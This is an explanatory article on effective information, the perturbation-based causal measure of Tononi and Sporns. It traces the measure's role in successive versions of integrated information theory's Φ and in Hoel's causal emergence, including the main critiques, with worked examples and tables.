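# Effective information: Tononi and Sporns's causal measure, and its role in Φ and causal emergence

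## What effective information measures

Effective information (EI) measures, in bits, how much one part of a system can affect another. To compute it, one replaces the outputs of the first part with random noise and calculates how much information the noise and the second part's response share. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns set out the measure in *Measuring information integration* (2003). They used it to build the first version of Φ (phi), a quantity that Tononi later proposed as a measure of consciousness. Its other main use began in 2013, when the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues applied it to whole systems to ask whether a coarse description of a system can be causally more informative than a detailed one.

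EI rests on two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H, is the uncertainty about which state it will take: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits. A loaded die has less, since some faces are a better bet than others, and a variable that never changes has none. Mutual information is the entropy that two variables share:

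MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Here H(AB) is the joint entropy of the pair. Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 0. If the second coin always matches the first, the joint entropy is only 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is the same whichever variable comes first, and it doesn't show why the two agree.

### From observed statistics to perturbation

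Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi presented in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it can integrate information. Elements can integrate information only if they affect one another, so the theory needs a measure of causal influence. The 2023 version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, still uses cause-and-effect power as its test.

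Entropy alone does not measure how much the parts of a system affect one another. Tononi's example is a digital camera whose sensor has a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, but no photodiode affects any other, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change the camera's performance.

Neural complexity, an earlier measure that Tononi, Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1994, came closer. To compute it, one finds the mutual information between each subset of a given size and the rest of the system, then averages the results. The averages for all sizes from one element to half the system are then added together. The total is high when the subsets have many states and those states correlate with the states of the rest of the system. But the probabilities come from the system's observed activity. When the camera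 points at an ordinary scene, neighbouring photodiodes tend to be in the same state because the same patch of wall lights them both. Their mutual information is then above zero, although they still don't interact.

The remedy was to perturb the system instead of only observing it. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel traces this step to Tononi's *Information measures for conscious experience* (2001) and to the fuller treatment that Tononi and Sporns published in 2003.

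### The definition

Take a set of elements and divide it into two parts, A and B. The effective information from A to B is

EI(A→B) = MI(A^Hmax; B)

where A^Hmax stands for A with its outputs at maximum entropy. One first replaces each element of A with its own independent noise source, so that every combination of outputs A could send is equally likely. If A has three on-off elements there are eight combinations, each with probability 1/8, and the noise has 3 bits of entropy. The noise then travels along A's ordinary connections while everything else runs by its usual rules, and one records which states of B follow which combinations. Those probabilities go into the formula for mutual information.

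The noise enters through A's outgoing connections, and B's states are measured without being set. Tononi and Sporns allow A and B to be parts of a larger system, so EI includes both A's direct effects on B and its effects through elements outside both parts.

The value of EI depends on the time step as well as on the pair of parts. Signals take time to travel, so in any system with a delay, the noise is independent of the state of B at the same instant, and EI measured at that instant is 0. Tononi gives the example of stimulating one half of a brain with many firing patterns. After a tenth of a millisecond, no pattern would have affected the other half, while after about 100 milliseconds, different patterns would have had different effects.

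The result counts as causal because nothing in the system sets the noise. In an undisturbed system, A and B may share information because A affects B, because B affects A, or because something else drives both. When noise sets A's output, only the first explanation remains. Hoel compares this with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, so the patients' own circumstances cannot explain the outcome. The noise also determines how often each output of A occurs, so EI depends only on the conditional probability of each response of B given each output of A.

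EI has a direction even though mutual information is symmetric, because EI(A→B) and EI(B→A) come from different experiments, with the noise on different sides. In general the two values differ. Neither can exceed the maximum entropy of the smaller part, because two variables cannot share more entropy than either one has. Hoel contrasts a light switch, which has 1 bit of EI over its bulb, with a dial that has 8 bits because its 256 settings produce 256 levels of brightness. If that dial is connected to a bulb that can only be on or off, EI drops to at most 1 bit. It reaches 1 bit if half the settings turn the bulb on. If only one setting does, EI is about 0.04 bits, because almost every setting has the same result. This fits Tononi's description of EI as high when connections are strong and specialized, and low when different outputs have little effect or always the same effect.

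Both papers describe the procedure as injecting noise into A and measuring the entropy of B's responses. This shorthand can mislead, because that entropy equals EI only if B responds without any randomness of its own. Otherwise, part of the entropy comes from B itself, and the mutual information subtracts that part.

For continuous variables, such as voltages, the experimenter must also choose the variance of the injected noise, because no distribution over an unlimited range has the highest entropy. The experimenter then uses the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which has the highest entropy for that variance. Suppose B equals A plus some background noise of its own. Then EI is ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the variance of the injected noise divided by that of the background noise. With equal variances, EI is 0.5 bits. If the experimenter quadruples the variance of the injected noise, EI rises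 to 1.16 bits for the same connection. An EI value for a continuous system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the perturbation was.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B can each be on or off, and B always copies A's state from the step before. Noise in A's output is on half the time. B follows it exactly, so H(A) = 1, H(B) = 1 and H(AB) = 1, which makes EI(A→B) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Putting the noise into B's output instead makes no difference to A, because no connection runs from B to A, so EI(B→A) = 0.

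Suppose next that A, left to itself, is always off. B is then always off too. Neither has any entropy, so an observer would measure 0 bits of mutual information between them. EI(A→B) is still 1 bit, because B would have been on if A had been.

In the final example, the copy gives B the wrong value in 10% of steps. With noise applied to A, each of the two matching pairs of states has probability 0.45 and each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0.05. A and B still have 1 bit of entropy each, but the pair now has 1.47 bits, so EI falls to 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the effective information because nothing marks which steps are errors, which makes every reading of B slightly uncertain.

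Perturbation can also distinguish systems that look identical from outside. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two binary elements that start in opposite states and swap values at every step. In one version, each element copies the other. In a second, each inverts its own previous value, with no connection between them. Both versions produce the same sequence, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. In both, A's state at one step perfectly predicts B's state at the next, and the observed mutual information is 1 bit. If noise is put into A's output, however, B copies the noise in the first version and is unaffected in the second, so EI is 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second.

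### Neighbouring measures

EI is easy to confuse with channel capacity, because engineers also think of a communication line in terms of noise in and response out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a channel's capacity as the highest mutual information between input and output that any distribution of inputs can achieve. EI uses the uniform distribution, so it can never exceed capacity and can be lower. The two are equal when the channel treats its inputs symmetrically, as the copy with 10% errors does. They differ in Hoel's example of a channel with four inputs, where the first three each produce one of the first three outputs at random and the fourth always produces the fourth output. With all four inputs equally common, the mutual information is 0.81 bits. A sender who used the fourth input half the time would get 1 bit through, which is the channel's capacity.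 EI covers all possible effects of A on B, as Tononi writes, but it averages over them with equal weight, so it can be less than the most A could convey.

Ay and Polani's own measure, information flow, also uses interventions on A to remove common causes, but it weights each intervention by how often A takes that state when nobody interferes. They chose these weights because injected noise shows how the disturbed system behaves, which is no direct guide to what passes between the parts in normal operation. A hydrologist can infer a river's undisturbed current by adding a little dye, but that works because flows of water add up, which flows of information do not. Ay and Polani describe their quantity as the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. If A is always off, its information flow to B is 0, however good the connection.

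The table compares the four measures, all from A to B and all in bits.

| Set-up | Observed mutual information | Information flow | EI | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A; A is on half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A; A is on a tenth of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A; A is always off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A with 10% errors; A is on half the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
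| A and B both copy a third element, a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four-input channel, all inputs equally common | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

Information flow, unlike the 2003 definition of EI, also lets one hold other elements fixed while intervening, which separates direct effects from indirect ones. In an example of Ay and Polani's, a coin W sets two elements, X and Y, to the same value, and a fourth element, Z, is on only when X and Y differ. Changing W therefore never changes Z, so both EI and the total information flow from W to Z are 0. When Y is held fixed, however, W has 1 bit of influence over Z. An EI of 0 can thus mean either that there is no route or that two routes cancel.

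Philosophers of biology reached much the same quantity through work on causal specificity. They had argued that some causes are more "specific" than others, meaning that varying the cause gives fine control over the effect. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) measured this as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect, and applied the measure to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. Their reference list includes Ay and Polani but not Tononi and Sporns. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, call the measure a rediscovery of EI. That seems right for uniform interventions, but Griffiths and colleagues also showed that specificity is not well defined until someone chooses a probability distribution over the cause,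 and a different choice gives a different measure. Simoes (2024) describes two further quantities inspired by this work, "causal entropy" and "causal information gain".

### A capacity, and the cost of measuring it

EI uses the uniform distribution so that the measured strength of a connection doesn't depend on how often its source is in each state. Comolatti and Hoel point out that if one used observed frequencies, a light switch would have more or less power over its bulb depending on how often people used it, and a system that had settled into a single state would contain no causation. The drawback is that EI gives states the system never visits the same weight as those it visits constantly.

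EI therefore describes what A could do to B, and two systems with the same EI may be doing very different things at the moment, or nothing. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, describe this as a distinction between capacity and process. A maximum-entropy distribution represents a system's potential, regardless of how the system behaves, while an empirical distribution describes its actual behaviour. The choice of distribution matters for a theory of consciousness because a system's capacity can stay the same while its activity starts and stops.

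One can calculate effective information (EI) on paper for a system whose rules are completely known, such as a circuit of logic gates. For any other system, measuring EI requires perturbing arbitrary groups of elements repeatedly and letting the system recover each time. Barrett and Seth judged this infeasible for any non-trivial system outside a simulation.

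## How effective information became Φ, and what replaced it

A system has an EI value for each way of dividing it into two parts. To get one number for the whole system, Tononi and Sporns looked for the division whose two sides affect each other least.

### The search for the weakest link

The procedure, as Tononi set it out in 2004, starts with a set of elements S and one way of dividing it into parts A and B. One adds EI in the two directions:

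EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

If any division gives a total of zero, Φ is zero. Otherwise, the totals need a correction for size before they are compared, because EI in each direction cannot exceed the maximum entropy of the smaller part. With eight on-off elements, for example, splitting off a single element limits the total to 2 bits, while an even split allows up to 8 bits. An uncorrected search for the lowest total would therefore nearly always split off a single element. Dividing each total by the maximum entropy of the smaller part corrects for this. The division with the lowest corrected total is the minimum information bipartition, and Φ is its uncorrected total.

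Φ can therefore be higher than the lowest total. If splitting off one of the eight elements gives 2 bits and an even split gives 4, the corrected values are 2 and 1. The even split has the lower corrected value, so Φ is its uncorrected total, 4 bits. Tononi notes that an even split usually gives the minimum.

One then repeats the search for every subset of two or more elements and discards any subset that lies inside a larger one with higher Φ. The remaining subsets with Φ above zero are the complexes. In Tononi's theory, each complex is a separate subject of experience, and elements outside it contribute nothing to that experience even if they send it signals. Suppose four on-off elements form two pairs, and the members of each pair copy each other. Each pair has 1 bit of EI in each direction, so its Φ is 2 bits. The pairs don't influence each other, so the set of four has a Φ of zero, and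 the system has two complexes.

The search soon becomes impossible as the number of elements grows. A set of n elements has 2^(n−1) − 1 bipartitions, which is 127 for eight elements and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns searched every bipartition of every subset of an eight-element network, 3,025 in all.

### Simulated networks

Most of the early results come from small linear networks, in which each element's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise. *Measuring information integration* compared one series of eight-element networks that had the same total connection strength but differed in how widely each element's connections spread. Φ was zero when the elements were independent, low when they all interacted in the same way, and highest in between, when their interactions were varied.

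Tononi later reported an eight-element network with a Φ of 74 bits, found by adjusting initially random connections to raise Φ. Each element connected to a different subset of the others, and every element could reach every other. Tononi compared this network with the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, two structures that exchange signals. By contrast, a network of three modules, each with eight strongly connected elements and few links to the other modules, broke up into three complexes, each with a Φ of 20 bits.

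The modular network represented the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness. Patches of cerebellar cortex tend to work independently, so on this account the cerebellum consists of many small complexes with low Φ. Modularity explains why the three modules together have no higher Φ than one module, but it doesn't explain the gap between 20 and 74 bits. Each module has as many elements as the 74-bit network, so the gap must come from the wiring inside the modules.

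In another simulation, Tononi joined three groups of elements, representing visual, auditory and higher areas, into one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. Deactivating the auditory group removed it from the complex but lowered Φ only to 57 bits. Tononi suggested that attention might likewise change which areas contribute to experience without much changing the amount of consciousness.

These figures come from models, not measurements of brains, and the bit values depend on the chosen noise levels. The simulations show that Φ is low for wiring like the cerebellum's and can be high for wiring like the cortex's. They cannot establish whether that difference is why the cerebellum contributes so little.

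### The effective information matrix

Φ was meant to measure the quantity of consciousness. To describe its quality, such as the difference between seeing blue and hearing a trumpet, Tononi used all the EI values inside a complex. These values form the effective information matrix, which lists EI from each subset of elements to every subset that doesn't overlap it. A complex of four elements has 50 such values.

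Tononi treated each element as one dimension of a "qualia space" and the EI values as the relations between dimensions. The state of all the elements at a given moment, silent as well as active, defines a point in this space that corresponds to a particular experience. Red and blue seem closer to each other than either does to a trumpet's sound, so EI should be higher among visual groups of neurons than between visual and auditory ones.

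Two four-element networks illustrate the idea. In the first, element 1 sends connections to the other three, and in the second, the elements form a chain from 1 to 4. Both have a Φ of 10 bits, but the first network's matrix has many more zeros, and in the chain's matrix the EI from elements 1 and 3 to elements 2 and 4 is twice as high as any other non-zero entry. By this account, the two networks would have the same amount of consciousness but different kinds. Tononi acknowledged that the matrix does not show in any simple way how the space is organized, and that mapping the differences between the senses onto it would first require a much better understanding of that space.

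### Dependence on the choice of variables

In 2006 Anil Seth and colleagues showed that a very simple network can have arbitrarily high Φ. Their example resembles a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory. Their network has n elements, and at each step element j sends a signal of +2^j if its level is zero or above and −2^j if it is below. Every element receives the sum of all the signals, so they all have the same level after one step. By the second step the network has settled permanently into one of two states, depending on the initial sign of the last element.

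Seth and colleagues proved that Φ for this network is n bits. With three elements, the signals are ±2, ±4 and ±8. If noise replaces the outputs of elements 1 and 2, their combined signal is −6, −2, 2 or 6 with equal probability. Element 3's level reveals which pair of outputs occurred, so EI is 2 bits. Noise in the output of element 3 gives 1 bit in the other direction, for a total of 3 bits. Every other division gives the same total. In a larger network, k noisy elements produce 2^k different sums, so EI is k bits in one direction and n − k bits in the other, which always add up to n bits.

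The same network can also be described by the signs of the levels alone, since an element's sign determines everything it sends. This does not change the network's behaviour, but each element now has only two states, and all the elements on the receiving side are in the same state. EI is therefore at most 1 bit in each direction, and Φ is at most 2 bits, whatever the size of the network.

Φ can also be infinite when variables are continuous. If two oscillators are so strongly coupled that they always keep in step, the phase of one reveals the phase of the other exactly. Dividing the cycle into m equal intervals gives a Φ of log₂ m bits, which grows without limit as the intervals shrink. The linear networks avoid this only because their background noise blurs the signal. Seth and colleagues accepted that other measures of complexity also depend on the choice of variables. The dependence matters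 more for Φ because only Φ is supposed to be the amount of consciousness a system has.

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) did not cite this objection in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, but their rules address much of it. They considered only elements with a finite number of outputs and defined an element's state as its output, since only outputs can affect other elements. This rule selects the description by signs. They also required that systems be analyzed in terms of elementary components. Suppose one unit with 2^n possible outputs copies another, so that the two appear to integrate n bits. If each unit is really a bundle of n on-off elements, each linked only to its counterpart in the other unit, the system consists of n separate pairs. Each pair integrates 1 bit, but the system as a whole integrates nothing.

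This requirement is hard to reconcile with what Tononi suggested in 2004, that Φ in the brain might be higher when the elements are cortical minicolumns (small groups of neurons that share inputs and outputs) instead of single neurons. He took the proper scale to be the one at which Φ is highest. Seth and colleagues replied that nobody can apply this rule if a suitable description can raise Φ without limit. A minicolumn is also not an elementary component. The requirement and the 2004 suggestion are compatible only if there is a rule for when a group of components counts as one unit, and Balduzzi and Tononi left that question to later work.

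*IIT 4.0* gives such a rule. A group of elements can serve as a unit only if it has more integrated information than any system built from a subset of those elements. The bundle of unconnected elements fails this test, while a minicolumn might pass. The brain's proper scale therefore remains open, with candidates from molecules to whole brain regions.

### Effective information for a single state

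In the 2004 version, Φ was a property of a system, whatever its current state. Tononi concluded that a brain with no active neurons would still be conscious, perhaps of nothing going on, as long as its neurons were ready to respond. The 2008 paper made both EI and Φ depend on the state the system has just entered.

The new EI concerns a system's past. One puts the system into each of its possible states with equal probability and records which of them lead to the current state. EI is the reduction in uncertainty about the previous state:

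EI(current state) = H(all possible previous states) − H(previous states that lead to the current one)

Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate this with three AND gates. Each gate receives the outputs of the other two and turns on only if both were on. The system has eight possible states, so the first term is 3 bits.

| Current state | Previous states that lead to it | EI in bits | Share of perturbations |
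|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 4/8 |
| 001 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 101 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 011 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

State 001 has only one possible cause among the eight starting states, so it yields 3 bits. State 000 has four possible causes, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it yields 1 bit. Half of the perturbations lead to 000, and the other half lead to four states that yield 3 bits each, so the average is 2 bits. This average is the mutual information between a uniformly random starting state and the next state, the whole-system form of EI that Hoel and colleagues adopted in 2013.

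Φ, now written φ, became the information that the whole system's state gives about its causes beyond what the parts give separately. Two unconnected pairs have 4 bits of EI as a system, but each pair accounts for 2 bits by itself, so φ is zero. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, confirmed that the 2008 measure is close to the older idea. Averaged over all states, it equals the mutual information between the whole system's successive states minus the same quantity for each part.

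Because φ depended on the system's current state, it could rise and fall while the wiring stayed the same, as consciousness does. In networks of up to a dozen elements, Balduzzi and Tononi found that φ was low when none or nearly all of the elements were firing, and higher in between. They compared the two extremes to coma and to generalized seizures, in which neurons fire together and consciousness lapses. They also judged that computing φ for parts of the human brain is infeasible, even with complete knowledge of the wiring, because there are too many partitions.

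### What the later versions keep and drop

*IIT 4.0* still imposes every possible state with equal probability, and it still looks for the partition that makes the least difference. But it replaces mutual information with a measure called intrinsic information. If s is the current state and s′ a possible next state, the effect side of the measure is

p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all starting states with equal weight. Mutual information adds up such terms for every next state and then averages over the starting states. Intrinsic information keeps only the largest term for the current state. A binary unit that copies its own last state with 10% errors has one term of 0.76 and another of −0.23. Their sum is its mutual information, 0.53 bits, while its intrinsic information is 0.76.

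The measure changed because experience is supposed to exist for the system itself, in one specific state, whereas an average over states describes the system as an outside observer would. Noise also affects the new measure differently. Adding a purely random unit to a perfect copying unit leaves their mutual information at 1 bit but lowers their intrinsic information to 0.5, because the probability now spreads over two outcomes.

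The quantity φₛ now measures a system's integration across its weakest partition, as Φ once did. Φ is now the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that subsets of the system specify, and of the overlaps between them. These causes, effects and overlaps form a structure that has replaced the EI matrix in explaining the quality of experience. The structure can be large even for a small system. One network of six units has a Φ of 11,452, while a less richly connected ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a Φ of only 7.65.

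In an April 2026 revision, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue that a system must also provide itself with alternative states, as well as select one of them. An experimenter can set a perfect copying unit to on or off, but left alone the unit has only one possible next state. They measure the available alternatives as −log₂ p(s′|s), which is zero when the next state is certain. Intrinsic information is now the smaller of this value and the earlier one.

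The table gives the results for a single binary unit that keeps its state with a certain probability and otherwise switches.

| Probability of keeping its state | Mutual information under uniform perturbation | Intrinsic information, IIT 4.0 | Intrinsic information, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.744 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

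The perfect copy, which has the highest possible EI, now scores the same as a coin toss. The three AND gates also drop to zero when analyzed as ideal gates, because each of their states has only one possible successor. Mayner and colleagues describe their motivation as conceptual and report no experiment that favours the new measure over the old one. They regard EI as an answer to a different question, about a system's overall causal structure.

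### One-way networks

The versions differ most on networks whose connections all run in one direction. Under the 2004 version, the four-element chain has a Φ of 10 bits. Dividing it in the middle cuts only the connection from element 2 to element 3, so all 10 bits come from that direction. The 2004 procedure adds the two directions together, so Φ can be positive even when one direction contributes nothing.

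In 2008, feedforward networks could still have a φ above zero. Balduzzi and Tononi calculated a φ of 0.3 bits for a tree-shaped feedforward network with all its elements silent, and 1 bit with all of them firing. The single element at the top was a bottleneck that kept φ low. In a grid-shaped feedforward network without this bottleneck, φ grew with the size of the network. Balduzzi and Tononi called such architectures inefficient, since they need many elements to reach a high φ, but did not exclude them.

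In *IIT 4.0* they score zero. A system must have both causes and effects within itself, and φₛ is the smaller of the cause and effect values instead of their sum. Partitions now also have a direction. As Marshall, Grasso, Mayner and colleagues (2023) explain in *System Integrated Information*, a partition can cut a part's inputs alone or its outputs alone. Every part must both affect the rest of the system and respond to it. The first element of a chain receives nothing from the others, so cutting its inputs makes no difference, and the chain is not a single system.

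This change follows from the theory's definition of existence as the power both to produce effects and to undergo them. An example in *IIT 4.0* shows how hard the change would be to test. Three small circuits each count eight coins and then open a gate, and they pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. Two have a φₛ of 2. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they do not affect it, so φₛ is zero and the circuit splits into three separate complexes. All three circuits are deterministic, so the 2026 revision would give zero for each. Because the circuits respond identically to every sequence of coins, no test of their behaviour could show which values are correct.

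## Causal emergence and the dispute over uniform perturbation

In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used the whole-system form of EI to compare descriptions of the same system. This form is the mutual information between a uniformly random state and the next one. The microscale is the most detailed description, and a macroscale groups some of its states or elements together. If EI is higher at a macroscale than at the microscale, they call the difference causal emergence.

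The claim is surprising because grouping adds nothing to the system. The microscale rules determine the rules at every macroscale, so one might expect the microscale description to contain all the causal information.

### Determinism and degeneracy

Three quantities determine whole-system EI:

EI = log₂(n) × (determinism − degeneracy)

Here n is the number of possible states, and log₂(n) is the size of the system in bits. Determinism is how surely each state fixes the next one:

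determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the current state) / log₂(n)

It is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state can lead to all n states with equal probability. Degeneracy is how far different states lead to the same successors:

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state, over all starting states) / log₂(n)

Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor, and 0 if all n states are equally likely at the next step. Grouping states always lowers log₂(n), so EI can rise only if determinism minus degeneracy rises by a larger factor than log₂(n) falls.

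For example, suppose a chain has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, while state 4 always leads to itself. States 1, 2 and 3 each leave log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state and state 4 leaves none, for an average of 1.19 bits. All four states are equally common at the next step, so the overall entropy is 2 bits. Determinism is therefore 1 − 1.19/2 = 0.41, degeneracy is 0, and EI is 2 × 0.41 = 0.81 bits.

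The macroscale description groups states 1 to 3 into a macrostate A and relabels state 4 as B. Each of these always leads to itself, so determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0. Since log₂(2) is 1, EI is 1 bit. The grouping halves the size of the system but more than doubles its determinism, so EI rises by 0.19 bits.

The gap is wider in larger chains of this kind. Hoel showed that if each of n − 1 states leads at random to any of those n − 1 states, and the last state always leads to itself, micro EI falls towards zero as n grows, while macro EI remains 1 bit.

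### Networks of logic gates

The main example from 2013 is a network of four on-off elements, each a noisy AND gate with two inputs. Its 16 states have an EI of 1.15 bits, out of a possible 4. Grouping the elements into two pairs, and counting a pair as on only when both its elements are on, raises EI to 1.55 bits out of a possible 2. Most of the improvement comes from reduced noise, with determinism rising from 0.34 to 0.78.

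A coarser description can also lower EI. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, show another grouping of the same network that lowers EI to 0.18 bits. Finding the best grouping therefore requires a search, and the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of states. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) counts 15 for four states and 4,140 for eight, and this growth rules out exhaustive searches of large systems.

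Causal emergence doesn't require noise. Hoel and colleagues also built a ring of six noiseless AND gates, whose EI is only 2.43 bits because many states have the same successor. Grouping the gates into three pairs by the same rule gives a ring in which each pair copies the one before it, and EI rises to 3 bits.

### Where the gain comes from

The micro and macro values come from different experiments. In the four-state chain, the micro experiment sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, which puts it in A three-quarters of the time and in B one quarter. The macro experiment sets the system to A half the time and to B half the time.

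Suppose the macrostates instead inherit the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. A and B still determine their successors, but there is less uncertainty to resolve, so the macro information is 0.81 bits, the same as at the microscale. If the probabilities from the macro experiment are instead applied to the microstates, the microscale also has 1 bit.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Micro information, bits | Macro information, bits |
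|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4: 1/4 each | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| States 1 to 3: 1/6 each; state 4: 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Causal emergence is the gain from 0.81 bits in the top row to 1 bit in the bottom row. The whole gain comes from making the perturbation uniform again after grouping the states.

This holds in general because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another variable. A macrostate is a function of the microstate, so under any single distribution of perturbations, the macro information can equal the micro information but never exceed it. In the ring of AND gates, uniform micro perturbations turn each pair on with probability 1/4, and the three pairs together carry 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits, exactly the micro EI. In the noisy network, the macro information under uniform micro perturbations cannot exceed the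 micro EI of 1.15 bits, so the 0.40-bit gain also depends on the change of distribution.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calling the gain "a normalization issue". In his example, the first seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. This gives 0.54 bits at the microscale and 1 bit after the first seven states are grouped together. Aaronson argued that a fair comparison must derive the macro distribution from the micro one. Anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the reverse, so the microstate must be at least as useful for prediction. He accepted macroscale explanations, such as that people scratch their noses because they itch, but rejected the idea that they threaten reductionism.

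### Macroscales as codes

Hoel's main defence treats the system as a communication channel. The four-state chain has the same probabilities as the four-input channel described earlier, whose capacity is 1 bit. A sender who treats each state as a separate message puts in 2 bits per step, but noise destroys 1.19 of them. Using only A and B reduces the input to 1 bit per step, so a 12-bit message takes 12 steps instead of 6, but it arrives without errors. On this view, a macroscale is like an error-correcting code, and some systems reach their full capacity only when one intervenes on them at a macroscale.

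Hoel calls the highest EI among the permitted models of a system its causal capacity. Causal capacity cannot exceed the channel capacity, but it comes closer as modellers allow themselves more choices, including leaving states out. For example, in one chain of eight states, six lead at random to any of the eight, and each of the other two always leads to itself. EI is 0.63 bits for the full chain and 1 bit for a model that contains only the two stable states.

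The analogy also explains when causal emergence is impossible. If a channel is symmetric in its inputs, uniform inputs already reach its capacity, so grouping states cannot increase effective information. This holds whenever each state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics at the smallest scale is like this.

The coding argument gives the extra 0.19 bits a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that they arise at the macroscale. Capacity depends on the micro transition probabilities, and the sender reaches it by sending microstates, such as 1 and 4. The macroscale identifies a good set of interventions on the microscale. The chain with six omitted states shows that leaving out the cases where the system is unpredictable can raise a model's EI.

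In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies to Aaronson that if macrostates inherited their probabilities from their microstates, the strength of the connection between a light switch and its bulb would depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". No experimenter would measure it that way. This is a good reason to use uniform perturbation when studying the switch by itself, but a weaker reason to compare the result with micro EI, which depends on the same kind of count. In the chain with n − 1 noisy states, dividing those states more finely lowers micro EI, although A and B behave as before.

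The same essay also concedes that nobody has proved EI to be the best or only measure of causation. A better measure might not show causal emergence.

### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, likewise object that the maximum-entropy distribution is extraneous to the system. They also criticize the macroscale models themselves, starting with what it means to set a macrostate. Hoel defines this as the average of setting each of its microstates. Suppose a macrostate has two microstates, one that always turns on a light and one that never does. On average, setting the macrostate turns on the light half the time. But any actual intervention must set one microstate or the other, so the effect of setting the macrostate is ambiguous until someone specifies which.

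Their other complaint is that abstraction and marginalization do not commute, meaning that grouping states and then dropping a variable can give a different result from dropping the variable first. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to itself. If states 1 and 2 are grouped into a macrostate M, the grouped model stays in M with probability 1/2 at each step, so it is still there after two steps with probability 1/4. If the middle step is dropped from the detailed model before grouping, both states in M lead to state 3 after two steps, so the probability of remaining in M is 0.

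Both problems affect only some groupings. In the four-state chain, states 1 to 3 have identical effects at the macroscale, so it doesn't matter which of them an experimenter sets, or whether one groups states or drops steps first. Hoel's revised theory, in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), excludes macroscales whose dynamics are inconsistent with those of the microscale, which is a reasonable answer to both problems. It doesn't answer the objection to uniform perturbation, because the four-state chain passes the consistency test and its whole gain still comes from the change of distribution.

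### Causal power or better explanation

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts that EI measures something useful but doubts that it measures causal power. EI belongs to the interventionist tradition, in which causes are things one can manipulate to change their effects. Dewhurst argues that this tradition is about which causal explanations work and cannot show that a macroscale has new powers. Any intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on its microstates. If grouping microstates increased the system's causal power, something at the microscale would also have to change, but grouping changes only the description.

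Dewhurst therefore regards causal emergence as explanatory. It can still be objective, because some macroscale regularities are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. Such patterns encode a system's behaviour more efficiently than a complete list of its details, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

In 2013 Hoel and colleagues had made the stronger claim that if causes at two scales cannot both produce an effect, the scale with the higher EI must be the one that produces it. They assumed that EI measures causal power, which is the point in dispute. Hoel has since abandoned the idea that a macroscale displaces the microscale, and now proposes that several scales can each contribute.

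His best case for macroscale causes is a thermostat that reads 20°C. Many other arrangements of the particles in the room would have produced the same reading, so the reading required the temperature but not that exact arrangement. This is a strong argument for explaining the reading by the temperature, but Dewhurst could accept it without accepting any new causal powers.

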